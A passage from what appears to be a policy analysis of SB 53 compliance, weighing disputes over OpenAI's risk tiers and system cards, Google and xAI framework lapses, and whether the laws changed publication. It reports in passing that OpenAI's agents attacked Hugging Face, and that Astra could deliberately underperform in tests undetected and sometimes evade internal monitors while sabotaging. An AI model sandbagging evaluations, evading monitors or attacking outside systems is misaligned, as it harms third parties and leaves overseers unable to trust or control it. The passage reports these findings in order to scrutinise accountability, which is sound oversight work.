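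If the note changed the framework's meaning rather than clarifying it, the change was arguably material. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days of a material change, so OpenAI's revision would have been due by 7 March. OpenAI promised only to make its meaning clearer "in future versions".

In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In September OpenAI wrote that its framework did require safeguards for internal use of Astra, because of both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. That fits the reading OpenAI had defended in February, but it doesn't show that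 anyone could have got that reading from the text at the time.

This is an alleged departure from a framework. The card was on time and complete on this point. Outsiders could argue about the safeguards in such detail largely because OpenAI had described which ones it had and which it lacked. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation is about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group stressed loss of control, which it said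 the older Preparedness Framework does not assess.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations.

The framework's text is looser than Nolan and Forlini's description of it as a commitment to give each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has no tier table for harmful manipulation, the fourth category, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It commits to publishing "details of these assessments" at launch, without mentioning the tiers. But the same document says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, which seems to require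 placing the model in one.

For cyberattacks, readers can work out the missing label by comparing the two documents. Tier 2 covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which is also how the Preparedness Framework defines High, so GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in tier 2. Tier 3 closely matches OpenAI's description of Critical, the level that Astra reached, so Astra belongs in tier 3.

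For loss of control, a model belongs in tier 2 if it does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert and can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could "sometimes" get past internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The card doesn't assign a tier for this risk, so readers have to guess whether OpenAI thinks the model evades detection "reliably".

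The article overstates the gap when it says that the cards have no section corresponding to any of the four categories. The Astra card's contents list includes long chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, with outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The card therefore contains much of the evidence on loss of control but lacks a conclusion in the framework's own terms.

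Only OpenAI knows whether it assigned tiers. If it did and left them out, the cards are arguably incomplete, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. If it never assigned them, it arguably departed from the framework, unless it can show that assigning them was not practicable. In either case, the complaint is not about lateness. Two months after the allegation, OpenAI still organized the capability assessment in the GPT-6.2 card by the Preparedness Framework's categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement.

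| Dispute | Late? | Incomplete? | Departure from a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, safeguards against misalignment | No | No | Yes on the critics' reading, no on OpenAI's |
| GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, risk tiers | No | Yes, if OpenAI assigned tiers and withheld them | Yes, if it assigned none and could have |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Yes, if it was a new or substantially modified model | Not the complaint | Possibly, if Google skipped tests its framework requires |
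| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Not the complaint | Not the complaint | Yes, unless coding models are exempt |

The last row predates SB 53 but shows the same pattern. According to Gallagher, a week after xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the same benchmark. xAI justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts by itself than in one that only chats, which seems right.

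The February case against OpenAI is the stronger of the two as a legal complaint, because the company admits its text could be read to require the safeguard in question. The September case may matter more to readers of the cards, because it concerns a risk that had already led to a real attack.

### What independent assessments have found

No independent study seems to have counted how many reports met California's deadline in 2026. The published assessments mostly cover the text of the law and the quality of the frameworks.

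Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) was published on 11 January, ten days after SB 53 took effect. It scores the law against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, on a four-level scale, and finds it "foundational but limited", with only partial or vague alignment. The analysis assesses the statute itself and was published before developers had had much chance to comply with or violate it.

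The most substantial study is the November report by Singer and colleagues, which advises California on the law but does not audit the companies. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say its approach depends on government bodies being able to verify what companies claim. They recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Both recommendations imply that the state can't yet do enough of the verification.

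Three of the report's contributors have since taken jobs with parties involved: one at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. These jobs are a reason to read the report's recommendations with some care, though they would matter more if the report had graded the companies.

The best evidence on the frameworks dates from just before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the developers' documents, and every company got below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". A company can hardly break a promise that has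 no definite content, so vague frameworks lead to arguments like those over GPT-5.3-Codex and the tiers.

The study also warns that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment unless developers publish change logs and reasons. SB 53 now requires developers to publish reasons for material changes, which should help, but it doesn't stop them from weakening their commitments. Gallagher criticizes Anthropic on this point. The company wrote a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 and kept its detailed promises in a voluntary policy. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

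Gallagher's article is the closest thing to a survey of compliance across companies, but it covers selected failures rather than a sample of releases, and the Midas Project is also the accuser in both OpenAI disputes. The article cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

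### Did the laws change anything?

OpenAI's three pre-2026 releases in the table also had same-day system cards. The two December cards, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), could reflect preparation for SB 53 taking effect in January. But OpenAI was already publishing same-day cards when it released GPT-5, the month before California's governor signed the bill.

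A run of cards published on time can also happen without any law. If OpenAI would have published on launch day 80% of the time anyway, the chance of six on-time releases in a row would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. At 50%, the chance would be about 1.6%, and the run would look like a real change. Nobody knows the actual rate, and the calculation assumes that the releases are independent, which the two GPT-5.6 releases hardly are.

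The stronger evidence comes from kinds of release that went without a system card at launch in early 2025. OpenAI has since provided a card with a preview for a handful of partners and documented cheaper models alongside the flagship. It also published *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) for a fast everyday model. But it had already published a separate addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex, a specialised version of an existing model, two weeks before the law applied.

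*GPT-5.6 August Updates* contains better evidence of the law's influence. It points readers to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports, and links to OpenAI's website, help centre and usage policies. SB 53's list of basic product information includes languages, a website, a means of contact and restrictions on use. A list of languages doesn't help readers judge whether a model is dangerous, and campaigners weren't demanding one in 2025, so the likeliest reason to put it in a safety document is that a statute requires it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's cards from before the law lacked these details.

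The frameworks show the laws' effect more clearly. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its announcement refers to "specific regulatory obligations". Anthropic wrote its compliance framework for SB 53. So the laws have caused companies to write documents they would not otherwise have written in that form. This does not show whether the documents made anyone safer. If Gallagher is right, one effect was to put the binding promises in a vaguer document than the voluntary ones.

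Public pressure is the main alternative explanation for the cards that came out on time. It fits the timing of OpenAI's improvement, which followed the bad press of spring 2025 and came before SB 53. It also explains some of what OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. The company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and published a progress report on Astra's safety before the launch. The attack can't explain the same-day cards of February and June, which came before it. It more plausibly affected the content of later cards, such as the Astra card's account of new controls on internal use.

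Preparation for the EU's rules is a partial explanation at best. A company that has finished a Model Report for the AI Office can produce a public card with little extra work, which would make launch-day publication easier from August 2025. But a company that cared only about complying with the EU's rules could have sent the report to the AI Office and published nothing, so companies that published must have had another reason.

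Customers may have wanted the cards too. The Astra card covers planted instructions, accidental deletion of data and unauthorised transactions at length, and these matter to a business that lets a model act on its systems. A company might publish such results on launch day simply to sell the product. There is little direct evidence for this, however. Contracts that made a purchase conditional on a system card would be much better evidence than the card's contents.

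OpenAI was also under pressures that other developers were not. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's Attorney General as a condition of restructuring, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics who think the company has kept only to the letter of the deal. The Attorney General, who could sue OpenAI over a late card, therefore already had leverage over it. The federal government was also in contact with the company about the GPT-5.6 preview and knew who the partners were. It would have made little sense to risk missing a published deadline under those conditions, so OpenAI is a poor guide to how xAI or Meta would behave under the same statute.

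On this evidence, the laws probably changed the form of the documents and may have led developers to publish them for more models. They seem to have had little effect on timing at OpenAI, because its documents were already mostly on time. The effect on Google or xAI could be much larger.

Comparing models above and below SB 53's compute threshold could help show whether the law is what makes developers publish on time. The law applies only to models above the threshold, while journalists, customers and campaigners care about popular models of any size. If a developer's cards are on time for models above the threshold but late for those below it, the law is the likelier cause. Pressure or habit explains more if the cards are equally punctual for both groups. The comparison needs training-compute figures, which developers seldom publish, though New York's list of registered developers should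 help a little from 2027.
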